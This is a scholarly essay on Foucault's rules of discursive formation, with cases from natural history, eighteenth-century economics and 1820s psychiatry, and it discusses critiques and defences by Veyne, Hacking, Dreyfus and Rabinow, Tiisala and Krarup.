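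The *field of memory* holds statements that nobody in the discipline accepts or discusses any longer, but to which people can still trace a line of descent or a break. An old legend under Linnaeus's last heading would be an example, since it records something people once believed and the naturalist doesn't need to refute it. Foucault thought this field was small in Classical natural history compared with that of later biology. In the Renaissance it was hardly distinguishable from the field of presence, because an ancient report counted as much as a recent one.

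Finally, *procedures of intervention* are the operations that people may legitimately perform on statements. They include translating ordinary descriptions into a more artificial language, or extending a method of description from plants to animals. One of Foucault's examples is rewriting a description as an entry in a table. For each of the five parts of a plant (roots, stem, leaves, flowers and fruits), a naturalist recorded the number of elements, their form, their arrangement and their relative size. For the reproductive organs, he counted the stamens and pistils, noted their shape and whether they formed a circle, a hexagon or a triangle in the flower, and compared their size with that of the other organs. Two people looking at the same plant should then write the same description, and a reader should be able to recognise the plant from it. Once naturalists had described many plants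 in this way, they could compare the entries and group the plants by chosen features.

This procedure helps explain how a concept can change while the word stays the same. "Genus" was an old term, but naturalists now used it for a place in a table of visible similarities and differences. "Structure", meaning the composition and arrangement of a plant's parts, was a new concept that suited this way of recording. The concept of an organism did not yet fit, because naturalists were recording visible surfaces and not how the inner organs depend on one another. Foucault dated that change to the end of the eighteenth century, when the French anatomist Georges Cuvier opened the specimens that others had kept in glass jars. Foucault remarked that before then "life itself did not exist", meaning that classical naturalists classified living beings but had no concept of life around which anyone could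 have built a science of biology.

The best evidence for common rules is that rivals followed them. The French naturalist Buffon constantly opposed Linnaeus and thought nature too rich and varied for such a rigid classification. Yet he too told naturalists to examine the form, size, number and position of an animal's parts. Foucault concluded that the two men used the same grid. The overlap is large, but he passed over a small difference. Buffon also listed "the very substance of the thing", which is not among Linnaeus's four variables.

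Foucault called the level at which these rules operate *preconceptual*. He held that they apply anonymously to everyone who undertakes to speak in the field, whatever that person thinks. He also conceded that his list mixes elements of different kinds, including rules of formal construction, rhetorical habits and relations between texts, some of them much older than natural history. A discipline's distinguishing feature is how people in it relate these elements, for instance how the order of a description suits its later conversion into a table. Webb adds that no discourse gets its identity from the relations between its concepts alone, because its objects and speakers always contribute too.

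A reader can check the table and the four variables in the naturalists' books, but it is harder to verify how a discipline's field of memory relates to the ways its members rank their statements. It is also harder to show that such a relation is specific to natural history rather than common to the whole period. Foucault saw enough analogies between natural history, general grammar and the analysis of wealth to treat them as parts of a larger grouping.

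### The analysis of wealth

Foucault used the word *strategy* for a theory or theme that a discursive formation makes possible, such as the eighteenth-century idea that all languages descend from an original one. Nobody has to plan a strategy in this sense. Foucault asked whether the rival theories in a field come from a common system, and his main example was seventeenth- and eighteenth-century writing on money, prices and trade.

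Foucault admitted that he could offer only a sketch. Each of his earlier histories had required him to concentrate on a different set of rules, and in *The Order of Things* he had done little more than point out where the theoretical choices lay. He wrote that a fuller analysis would have to wait for a later study.

The central notion in the sketch is the *point of diffraction*, a place where one set of rules yields incompatible alternatives, so that nobody can hold both without contradiction. The alternatives are also equivalent, because people arrive at them under the same conditions and by the same rules, and neither is simply a lapse in reasoning. People can derive a coherent series of further objects, concepts and statements from each alternative.

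The quarrel over the Scottish financier John Law shows how this works. At the end of the seventeenth century coin was scarce in France, trade declined, prices fell and people had trouble paying their debts. Law proposed paper money backed by land, but he backed his French system with a trading company instead. The system failed, and edicts in 1726 established a stable metal coinage. Foucault argued that both sides of the quarrel understood money as a *pledge*, a token that people accept because they can later exchange it for goods of equal value, whereas the usual account is that one side regarded it as a sign and the other as a commodity.

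The parties disagreed about what guaranteed money as a pledge. Law thought it was wealth outside the money, and his opponents thought it was the metal in the coin. The choice affected the money supply, because a state could print or destroy notes as trade required, but adjusting the amount of metal coin was difficult or even impossible.

Foucault's evidence for the common ground is uneven. He cites Locke and quotes Melon, Dutot and Forbonnais to show that people defined money as a pledge or an agreed equivalent. But he places Dutot in Law's party and Melon half-way between the two sides, and in this passage he quotes none of the four writers he lists as opponents. He does quote one critic, the economist Turgot, who wrote that money is merchandise and not a sign. Turgot also called money the common measure of all other merchandise, which is close to Melon's wording, so Foucault's reading isn't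 arbitrary. A sceptic could still say that he found agreement by choosing a definition broad enough to cover both sides.

The dispute about value, which Foucault had already used to argue against the idea that themes unify a discourse, is a better case because he could list the premises that the rivals shared. The Physiocrats and their opponents, whom he called utilitarians, both held that all wealth springs from the land, that the value of things is connected with exchange, that money represents the wealth in circulation, and that circulation should be as simple and complete as possible. But they worked through these propositions in opposite directions.

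The Physiocrats began with what people give in an exchange. Fruit that I pick and eat is a good, but it becomes wealth only if I have more than I want and someone else needs it. Turning goods into wealth costs something, because traders have to carry and store them, and a craftsman consumes as much in subsistence as his work adds to the price. On this view only farming produces a surplus, because the land yields far more than the labourer needs to live on. This surplus, the *net product*, goes to the landowner as rent, and the Physiocrats wanted all taxes to fall on it.

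The utilitarians, among them Condillac, Galiani and Graslin, began with what people receive. A man with too much wheat and a man with too much wine each give up something they have no use for and get something they want, so the exchange itself creates utility. A diamond is worthless to a hungry man, but if traders can bring it to a woman who wants to wear it, he can live on what she pays. Merchants and manufacturers therefore increase value whenever they make things satisfy more needs. The utilitarians could thus find a gain in a sale where the other school found a cost.

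Not every theory that the rules allow actually appears, and Foucault thought neighbouring discourses were one reason. He connected the choice to treat coins as signs with the work of grammarians and philosophers of the same period, who were analysing language and ideas as systems of signs. Neighbouring discourses can also limit each other. Psychiatry and organic medicine were almost indistinguishable until the end of the eighteenth century, and since then each has helped to set the limits of the other. When an old theory is put to new uses in a different setting, Foucault's explanation, as Webb puts it, is that the exclusions and permissions around the discourse have changed, not that a hidden meaning has come to light.

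Foucault found other reasons in practices outside discourse. Governments used the analysis of wealth in their decisions, and it played a part in the everyday practice of early capitalism, which was hardly theorised. He also wrote that in bourgeois societies since the sixteenth century, a particular group had always held the right to speak about economics, the ability to understand it and the power to act on it. He added that a discourse can be an object of desire or a place for fantasy, but did not develop this point for the writing on wealth.

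A simpler explanation is that the Physiocrats represented landowners and the utilitarians represented merchants. In 1966 Foucault accepted that membership of a social group can always explain why a person chose one system of thought over another, but he denied that it explains how anyone could think of the system at all. He assigned the study of who held which opinion, and of the interests at stake, to "doxology", a history of opinions, and limited archaeology to the conditions that made both opinions possible.

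By 1969 Foucault still denied that the theories were interests in disguise, but he now counted the bourgeoisie's hold on economic discourse, and that discourse's function in emerging capitalism, among its "formative elements". The two positions are hard to combine, because a historian can hardly describe how a class took possession of a body of theory without asking who held which views and what they stood to gain. Foucault also doesn't indicate how much weight such practices have. He remarks that the collapse of Law's scheme did not affect the validity of the theory of money as a pledge, but the collapse surely had a good deal to do with the return to metal.

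### How the four sets depend on one another

Foucault treated the four sets of rules as connected. The rules for objects, with their surfaces, authorities and grids, limit what the other three allow. Because Classical naturalists dealt with plants and animals as visible, classifiable individuals, they had to describe them in a fixed code and could not read them as a text full of hidden signs. Observers who record in code then fit new descriptions into a table and have no use for learned commentary on sacred texts.

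Theoretical choices also influence which concepts form. Physiocrats and utilitarians handled quantities and measurements differently, and the concept of the net product appears only among the Physiocrats. Foucault argued that the Physiocrats' theoretical choice produced this concept by using some of the eighteenth-century rules for forming economic concepts and leaving others unused, without altering the rules. The table matches each set of rules with the earlier book in which Foucault said he had given it the most attention.

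| Rules for forming | Question | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | What can people name, describe and dispute? | *History of Madness* (1961) |
| Enunciative modalities | Who may speak, from what site and in what position? | *The Birth of the Clinic* (1963) |
| Concepts | How do people order, borrow and rework statements? | *The Order of Things* (1966) |
| Strategies | Which rival theories are possible, and why do people adopt some of them? | No full study; some cases in *The Order of Things* |

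## Does "forming objects" mean that discourse creates the things?

Foucault's description of discourses as practices that form the objects they speak of can be read in at least three ways, as the example of homicidal monomania shows. On an *idealist* reading, Esquirol and Georget brought the illness into being by writing about it. On an *epistemic* reading, the killers and whatever troubled them already existed, and the doctors only made it possible to name the trouble, classify it and argue about it. An *interactive* reading adds that classifying people in a new way may also change them.

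### The idealist reading and the text

Some of Foucault's sentences sound idealist. He wrote that an object "does not pre-exist itself", and that he wanted to define objects without reference to "the foundation of things". If "object" means "thing" here, these sentences imply that mental illness did not exist until people spoke of it.

Other passages are hard to reconcile with the view that discourse creates things. Foucault's primary relations, such as those between families and courts, exist whatever anyone says about them. The history of the referent, which he left to others, would have no subject matter if there were nothing for the words to refer to. One question he left to that history is whether witches were unrecognised madwomen. An idealist could simply answer no, because nobody at the time spoke of them in psychiatric terms.

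Beaulieu and Fillion (2008), in a review of the full English translation of *History of Madness*, quote Foucault as saying around 1961 that what counted for him was "the investigation of the very origins of madness". They describe the book as evoking madness as the Other of reason and not as an object. In 1969 Foucault set aside almost the same ambition. He said he was not trying to recover what madness itself had been in some first, barely articulate experience, before people organised, distorted or perhaps repressed it in speech. In a footnote he turned this point against his own book on madness, noting that the theme recurs particularly in its preface. When a new French edition came out in 1972, he replaced that preface and dropped "Unreason" from the title. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote the foreword to the translation, saw in the fading of that word "all the signs of Foucault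 changing his mind about madness".

In 1961 Foucault wrote of a madness outside discourse, and by 1969 only the discourse seems to be left. This need not be a step towards idealism, because he gave up writing the history of that madness himself without ruling it out for others. He had probably also come to doubt that one deep experience lay beneath everything that different ages called madness, but he could doubt that and still accept that particular patients were ill.

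Readers have not always distinguished forming an object from creating the thing. Beaulieu and Fillion mention a doctor, Gerald Weissmann, who in 1982 held Foucault responsible for the schizophrenics wandering the streets of New York. They find this paradoxical because Foucault understood madness less as a mental condition than as a cultural situation.

### The golden mountain and the king of France

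Foucault's chapters on the statement contain his most careful discussion of the relation between what people say and what exists. He used two sentences that philosophers of language had long debated, "The golden mountain is in California" and "The present king of France is bald". Each seems to be about something that does not exist. In 1905 Bertrand Russell argued that the sentence about the king is false, because anyone who asserts it also asserts that France has a king. Peter Strawson replied in 1950 that the speaker only presupposes a king, and that if there is none, the question of truth does not arise. Foucault attributed to "logicians" the view that a proposition without a referent is neither more nor less true than its negation. This is close to Strawson's position, and Russell would have rejected it.

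Foucault's objection to both sides was that we have to know where to look for the golden mountain before we can say it is missing. In a geography book, the sentence concerns material objects with observable properties and a position on the map, and California has no such mountain. In a novel, it concerns an imaginary world, and it is right or wrong depending on whether that world allows for such a mountain. In the same way, the king of France is missing only if we take the statement to be about the world of present-day historical information. Strawson had already pointed out that people who used such a sentence in different reigns would be speaking of different kings. Foucault's version also covers fiction and symbols.

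Foucault applied the same argument to meaning. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense. Foucault replied that anyone who calls it meaningless has already ruled out that it describes a dream, belongs to a poem or carries a coded message.

Foucault called the domain that a statement presupposes its *referential*. It consists of "laws of possibility" rather than things or facts. These rules determine which objects people can name or describe in such a statement and which relations between them they can affirm or deny. The *referent* is the actual thing referred to, such as a mountain or king, if it exists. For Foucault, a statement always has a referential, even when its proposition has no referent.

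Foucault claimed too much when he wrote that what a statement is about, its domain, "alone decides" whether the proposition has a referent. This is plausible for a novel, because nothing outside the novel could show that its mountain is missing. In geography, the domain only determines what would count as finding the mountain, and someone still has to look to learn whether it exists.

The Mountains of Kong are a historical counterpart to the golden mountain. In 1798 the English geographer James Rennell drew this range across West Africa, and mapmakers copied it for most of the nineteenth century. Geographers could name the range, give it a position and connect it with the course of rivers, so it was an object of their discourse. At the end of the 1880s the French officer Louis-Gustave Binger travelled through the region and found no such mountains. Rennell and Binger both worked within the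 rules of geography, but those rules could not settle whether the range existed without Binger's journey.

The referential therefore fits the epistemic reading well. Someone who says that a prisoner suffers from homicidal monomania presupposes a domain in which an illness can consist of a single impulse in a person whose reason is otherwise sound, and a crime can be a symptom. A judge in 1750 had no such domain and would hardly have known how to confirm or deny the diagnosis. Once the domain existed, doctors could disagree about whether a given prisoner had the illness, and later about whether anyone had it.

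### Veyne and the nominalist reading

The historian Paul Veyne, a friend of Foucault's, defended a stronger interpretation in his 1978 essay *Foucault Revolutionizes History* (in Arnold Davidson's collection *Foucault and His Interlocutors*, 1997). Veyne took Foucault to be a nominalist, someone who thinks that general terms such as "madness" or "the state" do not name things that persist through history. On this view, there are only particular practices and whatever takes shape within them.

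Veyne explained the idea through the end of gladiator fighting in the fourth century, an example he took from the historian Georges Ville. The emperors' conversion to Christianity does not explain why the fights stopped, because Christians condemned public spectacles in general and thought the theatre worse than the arena, yet the theatre flourished. Nor had rulers simply become more humane, since pagan emperors had forbidden human sacrifice among their Celtic and Carthaginian subjects while putting on fights to the death.

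In Veyne's explanation, the emperors had begun to govern differently. The pagan emperor behaved like a man in charge of a flock on the move, who wanted the animals to stay strong and did not mind what they enjoyed. The Christian emperor behaved like a father to his people, and would not let his children have gladiators, however much they wanted them. Veyne concluded that each practice of government had its own object, and that there was no constant thing called "the governed" towards which rulers had changed their attitude.

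Veyne held that madness "exists as an object only in and through a practice". Without the practice there is still what he called the *material* for madness, such as behaviour and the state of the nerve cells. He compared this material to a block of stone, which becomes a keystone only when it has its place in a structure. Similarly, someone who eats human flesh really does eat it, but is a cannibal only where other people treat this as significant. For this reason Veyne denied that Foucault was an idealist. When he showed Foucault the essay, Foucault answered, in Veyne's rough report, that he had never written that madness does not exist, although one could write it. Even if madness does not exist, he added, "it is not therefore nothing".

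The keystone comparison fits some categories well and others poorly. Veyne asked why anyone should look at behaviour and nerve cells rather than fingerprints, and he held that only a practice makes differences in behaviour and nerve cells matter. But differences between fingerprints do not make people ill. If a change in the brain leads to paralysis and death whether or not anyone has noticed it, there is a reason to single it out that doesn't depend on any practice.

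Veyne also argued that because societies have understood madness in such different ways over twenty-five centuries, we may presume that no natural object lies behind it. This does not follow, since people have explained eclipses and plagues in equally different ways, and both are natural phenomena.

In *Did Foucault Revolutionize History?*, Franchetti (2011) replies to Veyne. He accepts that Foucault was a nominalist but thinks Veyne exaggerated his nominalism. He argues that some human traits, including vanity, greed, lust and love, appear in every period, and that a historian who ignores them has no background against which to see what is peculiar to one period. He relies partly on a 1986 article by the French philosopher Marcel Gauchet, who granted that historians need some nominalism, because new forms appear in history and any full explanation of them would miss what makes them incomparable.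 But Gauchet accused Veyne of breaking his own rules, and remarked that a nominalist always risks meeting a stricter nominalist who will catch him in a realist illusion.

Gauchet's remark points to a real difficulty. Veyne denied that "madness" and "the governed" name constant things but kept the term "practice", and a stricter nominalist could ask whether that word names the same kind of thing in a Roman amphitheatre and in a modern hospital. Franchetti's argument is less effective against what Veyne wrote about madness. Even if vanity and lust are permanent, it does not follow that madness is, and Veyne had granted that sexual organs, and something that people before Freud called the sex drive, exist beneath the practices.

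### "Let's suppose that madness does not exist"

In January 1979, in his lecture course *The Birth of Biopolitics* at the Collège de France, Foucault explained the method of his work on madness. He had supposed that madness does not exist, and then asked what a historian can make of the events and practices that people seem to have organised around it. He had not tried to settle from the historical record whether madness exists. He contrasted this method with historicism, which starts from a universal and shows how history changes it. He now wanted to treat the state, society and the sovereign the same way, beginning with what people did and thought when they governed.

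Read this way, the supposition resembles the presumption of innocence, which a court adopts as a rule for conducting the trial before it has decided whether the defendant did what he is accused of.

By the end of the lecture, however, Foucault had moved from supposing that madness does not exist to asserting it. He said that practices, once coordinated with a *regime of truth*, can make "what does not exist" become something, even though it still does not exist. His examples were madness, disease, delinquency and sexuality. He denied that such a thing is an error or an illusion, because real practices mark it out in reality. This is close to the answer that Veyne had reported a few months earlier, but Foucault gave no argument for moving from the supposition to the assertion.

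Foucault's claim is easier to accept for some of his examples than for others. He went on to say that politics and the economy are neither things that exist nor illusions. A state consists largely of what officials, soldiers and taxpayers do, so it makes some sense to say that it is real but not a thing separate from their practices. Disease is a more doubtful example, because an infection can run its course without anyone having a name for it.

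A week later Foucault described his aim in a way that avoids the problem. He wanted to find the conditions that had allowed people to say things about madness that could be true or false by the rules of, for example, medicine or psychoanalysis. He was not trying to show that psychiatry is oppressive because it is false or, in a more sophisticated argument, because it is true. He called the set of rules for establishing which statements in a discourse are true or false a *regime of veridiction*, or truth-telling. He thought psychiatry acquired such rules in places of confinement that originally had more to do with law and policing. So he looked for the rules in institutions at least as much as in statements.

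In the same lecture he remarked that nineteenth-century doctors had said many stupid things about sex, and that some of what they asserted as truth was perhaps not true. He could hardly have said this if he believed that discourse creates its things, because the disorders would then have been whatever the doctors said they were. As with the referential, the rules determine which statements can be true or false, and people can still make false ones.

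### When the objects are people

A patient can hear what her doctor says about her, and neither the referential nor Veyne's block of stone accounts for that. Hacking, whose work owed a good deal to Foucault, made this central to his own thinking. In his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* (2006), he wrote that groups such as the obese, the homeless or geniuses are "moving targets", because investigating them changes them. He called this the *looping effect*. We nevertheless think of such groups as definite classes with definite properties, he wrote, and expect to help, control or emulate them better as we learn more. He used *making up people* to describe a science creating a kind of person that in a certain sense did not exist before.

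Multiple personality is his best-known case. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, after their profession had largely forgotten similar cases from the previous century. Unhappy people started to show the symptoms doctors expected, and then stranger ones. The first patients had two or three personalities, and within a decade the average was seventeen. Psychiatrists made this part of the standard description, which the next patients encountered in clinics and on television.

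In this loop, a classification offers people a way to understand and express their distress, and some of them come to live by it. Experts observe how these people behave and revise the classification, and the next group of people meets the revised version. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, notes that the people can change so much that the experts come to regard the original classification as obsolete.

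Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, distinguished *interactive kinds*, whose members can respond to how others classify them, from *indifferent kinds*, whose members cannot. Quarks are an indifferent kind, since a quark is not aware that physicists call it one. Physicists can act on quarks, but describing them has no effect on them. Bacteria are a slightly harder case, because people classify them as harmful and then use drugs against them, and the bacteria become resistant. But they react to the drug rather than the classification, and would react in the same way if someone had spilled the drug by accident.

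Hacking allowed that one condition might be of both kinds. If autism is at bottom a particular neurological pathology, that pathology would be unaffected by what anyone called it. But autistic people, their parents and their teachers would still respond to the diagnosis, and the experience of being autistic would change as the diagnosis changed.

Hacking and Veyne differ here. A stone does not come to see itself as a keystone, but a woman who learns that she has multiple personalities may remember her childhood differently and behave differently with her family. Hacking called his position *dynamic nominalism* in an earlier essay, also titled "Making Up People" (1986), because a kind of person emerges together with its classification.

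The interactive reading goes beyond *The Archaeology of Knowledge*. Foucault's chapter on objects describes five relations between courts, doctors, hospitals and norms, but does not discuss how patients react to a diagnosis. He could have found some support for the interactive reading in the psychiatry of the 1820s. Esquirol described mothers who heard that Henriette Cornier had murdered a neighbour's child and were then frightened by an urge to kill their own children. They were probably reacting more to news of the crime than to the doctors' category, so this is at best a weak example of looping.

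Tsou (2025) treats looping as the main mechanism in Hacking's account of how classifications and people affect each other, and gives autism and homosexuality as further examples of classifications that gave people new ways to understand themselves. But he argues that looping is a poor criterion for separating the human sciences from the natural sciences. Dog breeders, for example, classify their animals and then breed them to fit the classification, though the dogs are unaware of it. Tsou also argues that biological kinds support stable inferences from known cases to new ones. If so, a psychiatric category with a biological basis might stay fairly constant even as its members respond to their diagnosis. Looping therefore does not show that a category has no underlying illness.

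### Two diagnoses from the 1820s

Foucault traced paranoia back to monomania and general paralysis back to chronic encephalitis. Monomania and general paralysis both took shape as diagnoses in or near Paris at about the same time, but their later histories were very different.

General paralysis of the insane was a common and fatal illness in nineteenth-century asylums. Antoine Bayle, a young doctor at the Charenton asylum, described it in his 1822 thesis and a longer book in 1826. His patients typically began with delusions of wealth or rank, became violently agitated, and ended in dementia, while their speech and movement failed. Doctors had usually considered the paralysis a complication of insanity. Bayle attributed both to one disease, a chronic inflammation of the membranes around the brain, which he found at autopsy.

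Foucault's headings fit both general paralysis and homicidal monomania. Families noticed the future paralytic's boasts and reckless spending, and asylum staff noticed his slurred speech. Courts and newspapers drew attention to murders without a motive. Asylum doctors claimed the authority to diagnose both conditions. Bayle's grid combined the organs of the body with the stages of a life history, while Esquirol's relied on the faculties of the soul. Bayle could connect the ward with the autopsy room, and Esquirol and Georget could connect the clinic with the courtroom. A historian applying the scheme in 1840 would have found both objects well formed.

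In 1854 Jean-Pierre Falret, a former pupil of Esquirol, published an article denying that monomania exists. He argued that a doctor who thoroughly examines patients diagnosed with it always finds that the disturbance goes beyond a single idea. Psychiatrists gradually abandoned the diagnosis and found other explanations for motiveless murders, including degeneration.

The diagnosis of general paralysis survived. In 1857 two doctors in Kiel, Friedrich Esmarch and Willers Jessen, suggested that syphilis caused it. Their colleagues argued about this for half a century, because many patients had no record of syphilis and most people with syphilis never became paralytic. In 1897 Krafft-Ebing reported that a doctor had inoculated nine paralytic patients with matter from syphilitic sores. None developed the sore that marks a first infection, which suggested that all nine already had syphilis. Fritz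 Schaudinn and Erich Hoffmann identified the bacterium that causes syphilis in 1905, and August von Wassermann and his colleagues introduced a blood test in 1906. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the bacterium in the brains of 12 of 70 patients who had died of general paralysis. From the 1940s doctors could treat general paralysis with penicillin.

This history contradicts the idealist reading. The bacterium was damaging the brains of Bayle's patients while he was blaming an inflammation, and they would have died whatever he had written. The history is compatible with the epistemic reading, because bacteriology needed laboratories, recognised experts and its own rules of proof, and without them nobody in 1822 could say anything true or false about a bacterium in a paralytic's brain.

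Veyne could reply that the infection was only the material from which doctors had made a form of madness. He would be partly right, because doctors came to see general paralysis as a late stage of an infection once they knew the cause. Noguchi and Moore did not discover what madness is, so one can still be a nominalist about madness as a whole, a label that covers many different troubles. But Veyne's presumption that no natural object lies behind such categories fails for at least one of the illnesses that psychiatrists had placed under that label.

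On the epistemic reading, doctors formed homicidal monomania in the same way they formed general paralysis. This is both the strength and the weakness of the reading, because we can't tell from how people became able to talk about something whether it exists. That applies to "AGI" as much as to a diagnosis.

A defender of Foucault might object that the difference was visible from the start, since Bayle could point to a lesion and Esquirol often had only the crime. A careful description would record this. But to conclude that Bayle's object was the sounder one, a historian has to judge that the lesion was regularly present and was connected to the symptoms, which is the kind of medical judgement that archaeology sets aside. Appealing to the body also did not guarantee that an object was sound. The anatomist Franz Joseph Gall had claimed to find an organ of murder in the brain, but no such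 organ exists.

The term "homicidal monomania" had some basis in reality, since the murders happened and some of the murderers were probably very ill. Esquirol's description fails because the murderers did not share a single illness that left the rest of the mind sound. The psychiatrists who rejected his diagnosis went on arguing about the same crimes.

With multiple personality, the answer may also depend on the date. Hacking held that in 1955 it was not a way to be a person, because people did not experience themselves that way. By 1985 many people lived as multiples, and psychiatrists had helped bring that about, though it is still open to dispute whether a single disorder lay behind their experience.

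## Do the rules of formation explain anything?

The rules of formation are the conditions under which a discourse's objects, ways of speaking, concepts and theories exist. They can't show whether homicidal monomania was a real illness, but they might explain why doctors could speak of it in the 1820s when a judge in 1750 could not. Foucault seems to have wanted them to explain this. He defined a system of formation as "a complex group of relations that function as a rule", and wrote that it lays down what people must connect to make a certain statement, use a certain concept or work out a certain theory.

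Foucault wrote that these rules operate "according to a sort of uniform anonymity, on all individuals who undertake to speak" in a given field. He did not trace them to anybody's decision. On his account, it was no coincidence that Buffon followed almost the same grid as his rival Linnaeus, although Buffon had never agreed to it. Critics have asked what kind of rule could work this way.

### The objection of Dreyfus and Rabinow

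Dreyfus and Rabinow devoted a chapter of their book to what they called the methodological failure of archaeology. Their main argument has six steps.

1. Foucault wants the rules to account for what people said. In his reply to the Paris circle, he even asked historians to show why a given statement could not have been other than it was.
2. A rule may simply describe a regularity. People then speak in accordance with it, but it plays no part in producing their words and so does not explain them.
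3. Foucault asks for more than description. He writes that a system "makes possible and governs" the formation of objects and concepts, and that statements obey regularities.
4. If the rules govern speakers, Foucault owes an account of how they do it. The candidates are causal laws, rules in speakers' minds, a background of shared practices, and formal structures in the brain.
5. Foucault rejects or cannot use any of these.
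6. He is left with "regularities which regulate themselves". He has found patterns in discourse and then treated the patterns as the conditions that produce it.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Foucault rejected the first two candidates when he wrote that systems of formation do not originate in people's thoughts, and are not institutional or economic forces that impose themselves on discourse. The appeal to shared practices comes from Martin Heidegger, for whom people can make sense of what they say and do only against a background of everyday skills and customs. According to Dreyfus and Rabinow, Foucault could not use this because he meant to describe discourse from outside, without relying on what it means to its participants.

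The last candidate comes from Noam Chomsky and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. They held that the formal rules of grammar or myth are realised in the brain and so get their force from the laws of nature. This could work only for rules common to all cultures and periods, but Foucault's rules change. Those of Classical natural history lasted about a century and a half, far too short a time for the human brain to change.

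English grammar shows why the difference between describing and governing matters. English speakers say "a big red barn" and hardly ever "a red big barn", though most have never heard of a rule about the order of adjectives. A linguist who writes down the rule describes their habit accurately, but the written rule doesn't cause the habit. It presumably comes from the speech they heard as children, or from something about how human beings process language.

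Dreyfus and Rabinow thought Foucault should have stopped at description. They found that his studies of labour, language and life in *The Order of Things* made an "extremely convincing case" for regular connections between what people say and what counts as an object for them. Their objection is therefore to his claim that the rules produced these connections, and it leaves most of his historical results intact.

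Dreyfus and Rabinow also accused Foucault of falling into a trap he had described in 1966. In *The Order of Things*, he argued that thinkers since Kant had treated man as an "empirico-transcendental doublet", both one object of knowledge among others and the being whose capacities make all knowledge possible. Dreyfus and Rabinow replaced "man" with "discourse" in several of his sentences and found that they fitted his own position, in which discourse had become both a series of historical events and the ground that made those events possible.

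Webb defends Foucault on this point. He argues that Foucault drew on Bachelard, the philosopher of mathematics Jean Cavaillès and the philosopher Michel Serres, who all thought that even the formal basis of mathematics was historical. From them Foucault could take the idea of conditions that are entirely historical, with no timeless level underneath. If Webb is right, the charge that Foucault repeats Kant's division fails. The main objection does not depend on that charge, though, because one can still ask how a historical condition affects a naturalist at his desk.

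### Conditions that force nobody

Dreyfus and Rabinow's second and third steps overlook that a condition can explain why something did not happen without making anyone act. A candle in a sealed jar goes out because the oxygen runs out, although oxygen alone would not have lit it. Similarly, if nobody had yet connected the clinical examination with criminal responsibility, that would help explain why no doctor diagnosed homicidal monomania in court. Once the connection existed, Esquirol could make the diagnosis but did not have to.

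Foucault's definition fits this reading, since it concerns what people must connect for a statement to be possible. Other passages don't, such as the one where he wrote that he was looking for a principle by which only the groups of signs people actually produced could have appeared. Dreyfus and Rabinow conclude that, for Foucault, the serious statements people made at a given time were the only ones anyone could have seriously entertained.

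This conclusion conflicts with Foucault's chapter on theories, where he called a discursive formation "essentially incomplete" because neighbouring discourses and outside practices exclude some of what its rules allow. So he held a strong view in some places and a modest one in others, and the objection damages the strong view much more.

The modest view still depends on knowledge that Foucault does not supply. We understand why a candle needs oxygen because we know some chemistry. Similarly, a doctor could not give a diagnosis in court without some link between medicine and law, and we understand why because we know how courts work, including who may testify and what judges accept as proof. Most of this knowledge is about institutions, and Foucault gave no general account of how they make such a link effective.

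### Norms that nobody has written down

The philosopher Tuomo Tiisala answered Dreyfus and Rabinow in his 2015 paper *Keeping It Implicit* by defending the rules of formation as norms that are implicit in what people do. He rejects the premise behind the fourth step, that a rule can govern speakers only if they have it in mind or it acts on them as a cause. People can treat a statement as in order or out of order without being able to state the norm they are applying. Such a norm is more than a description of what usually happens, because people count a departure from it as a mistake.

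The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars explained how implicit norms can have effects. Adults correct children's speech until it follows the pattern the adults consider right. The child's speech follows the pattern because of this training, even though she is not aiming at it, so any explanation of how she talks has to include the norm. A botany student in the 1750s could have learned in the same way. If he described a flower's scent and left out its stamens, his teacher would have sent him back to count them, and in time he would have counted stamens without thinking about it. The teacher enforces the norm, so the norm does not have to regulate itself.

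Dreyfus and Rabinow had considered something similar. They noted that for Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein, linguistic practices can sustain norms, and grammarians' rules are only rough summaries of those norms. They denied that Foucault could adopt this view, since he wanted an explanation deeper than social practice and treated discourse as autonomous. The disagreement therefore depends on whether teaching and correcting are part of a discursive practice. Foucault's chapter on doctors suggests that they are, because it lists teaching, professional standards and legal qualifications among the things that give a doctor's words their standing.

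Tiisala's defence works best for rules that somebody could notice being broken. A teacher could see that a student had forgotten the stamens. It is much harder to imagine a teacher correcting a student for wrongly relating the field of memory to the ranking of statements, the sort of relation Foucault said distinguishes one system of concepts from another. Perhaps teachers' many small corrections together kept such a relation in place. A historian would have to show this case by case, using textbooks, reviews and quarrels.

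### What makes a discourse change?

Even if norms of this kind explain why people keep speaking in the same way, they don't obviously explain why people stop. Béatrice Han raised a similar problem in *Foucault's Critical Project* (2002). As Krarup reports it, she argues that Foucault must attribute the power to transform a discourse either to anonymous structures or to "the reflective activity of the subject". If structures settle what people can say, it is hard to see how they could lead anyone to break with them. If people change a discourse by reflecting on it, Foucault has brought back the thinking subject he had removed from the centre of history.

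Krarup thinks the dilemma can be overcome, because he sees the archaeologist's task as collecting statements that contradict each other and looking for the shared problem that lets them exist side by side. The rules are then more like a question that speakers keep answering in incompatible ways than like laws they obey. People in the field may never state the problem, and nobody has a solution to it.

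Krarup takes one example from Althusser's reading of Marx. Economists such as Adam Smith and David Ricardo asked about the value of labour, the activity of working, but answered with the price of labour as something workers sell to employers. They contradicted themselves because they had no separate concept for what Marx called labour power, a worker's capacity to work. Another example comes from *Discipline and Punish*. During the first half of the nineteenth century, the French argued about whether to pay prisoners for their work. Wages seemed necessary to make prisoners moral and industrious, but also seemed contrary to the idea of punishment. Krarup thinks both sides were dealing with one problem, how to order a mass of individuals as cheaply and completely as possible while keeping them productive.

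On this view, a discourse is transformed when a new problem replaces the old one. The two can overlap for a long time, even within one author's sentences, as Krarup thinks they did in Kant. He argues that Foucault didn't need to choose a general cause of change in advance, such as consciousness, because comparison shows where each change took place. He thinks Foucault's model was Dumézil's example of the regular difference between Latin *pater* and English *father*. German *Vater* has the f-sound too, so the shift from p to f must have happened before English and German became separate languages.

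The linguistic example supports Krarup against those who think that archaeology can't deal with change at all. It doesn't answer Han, because the comparison dates the shift from p to f without explaining it. Krarup comes closer to an explanation at the end of his article, where he writes that new answers become possible whenever "we realize" that we have been trying to solve the wrong problem. But people who realise this are reflecting on their own thinking, which is one of the two options Han offered.

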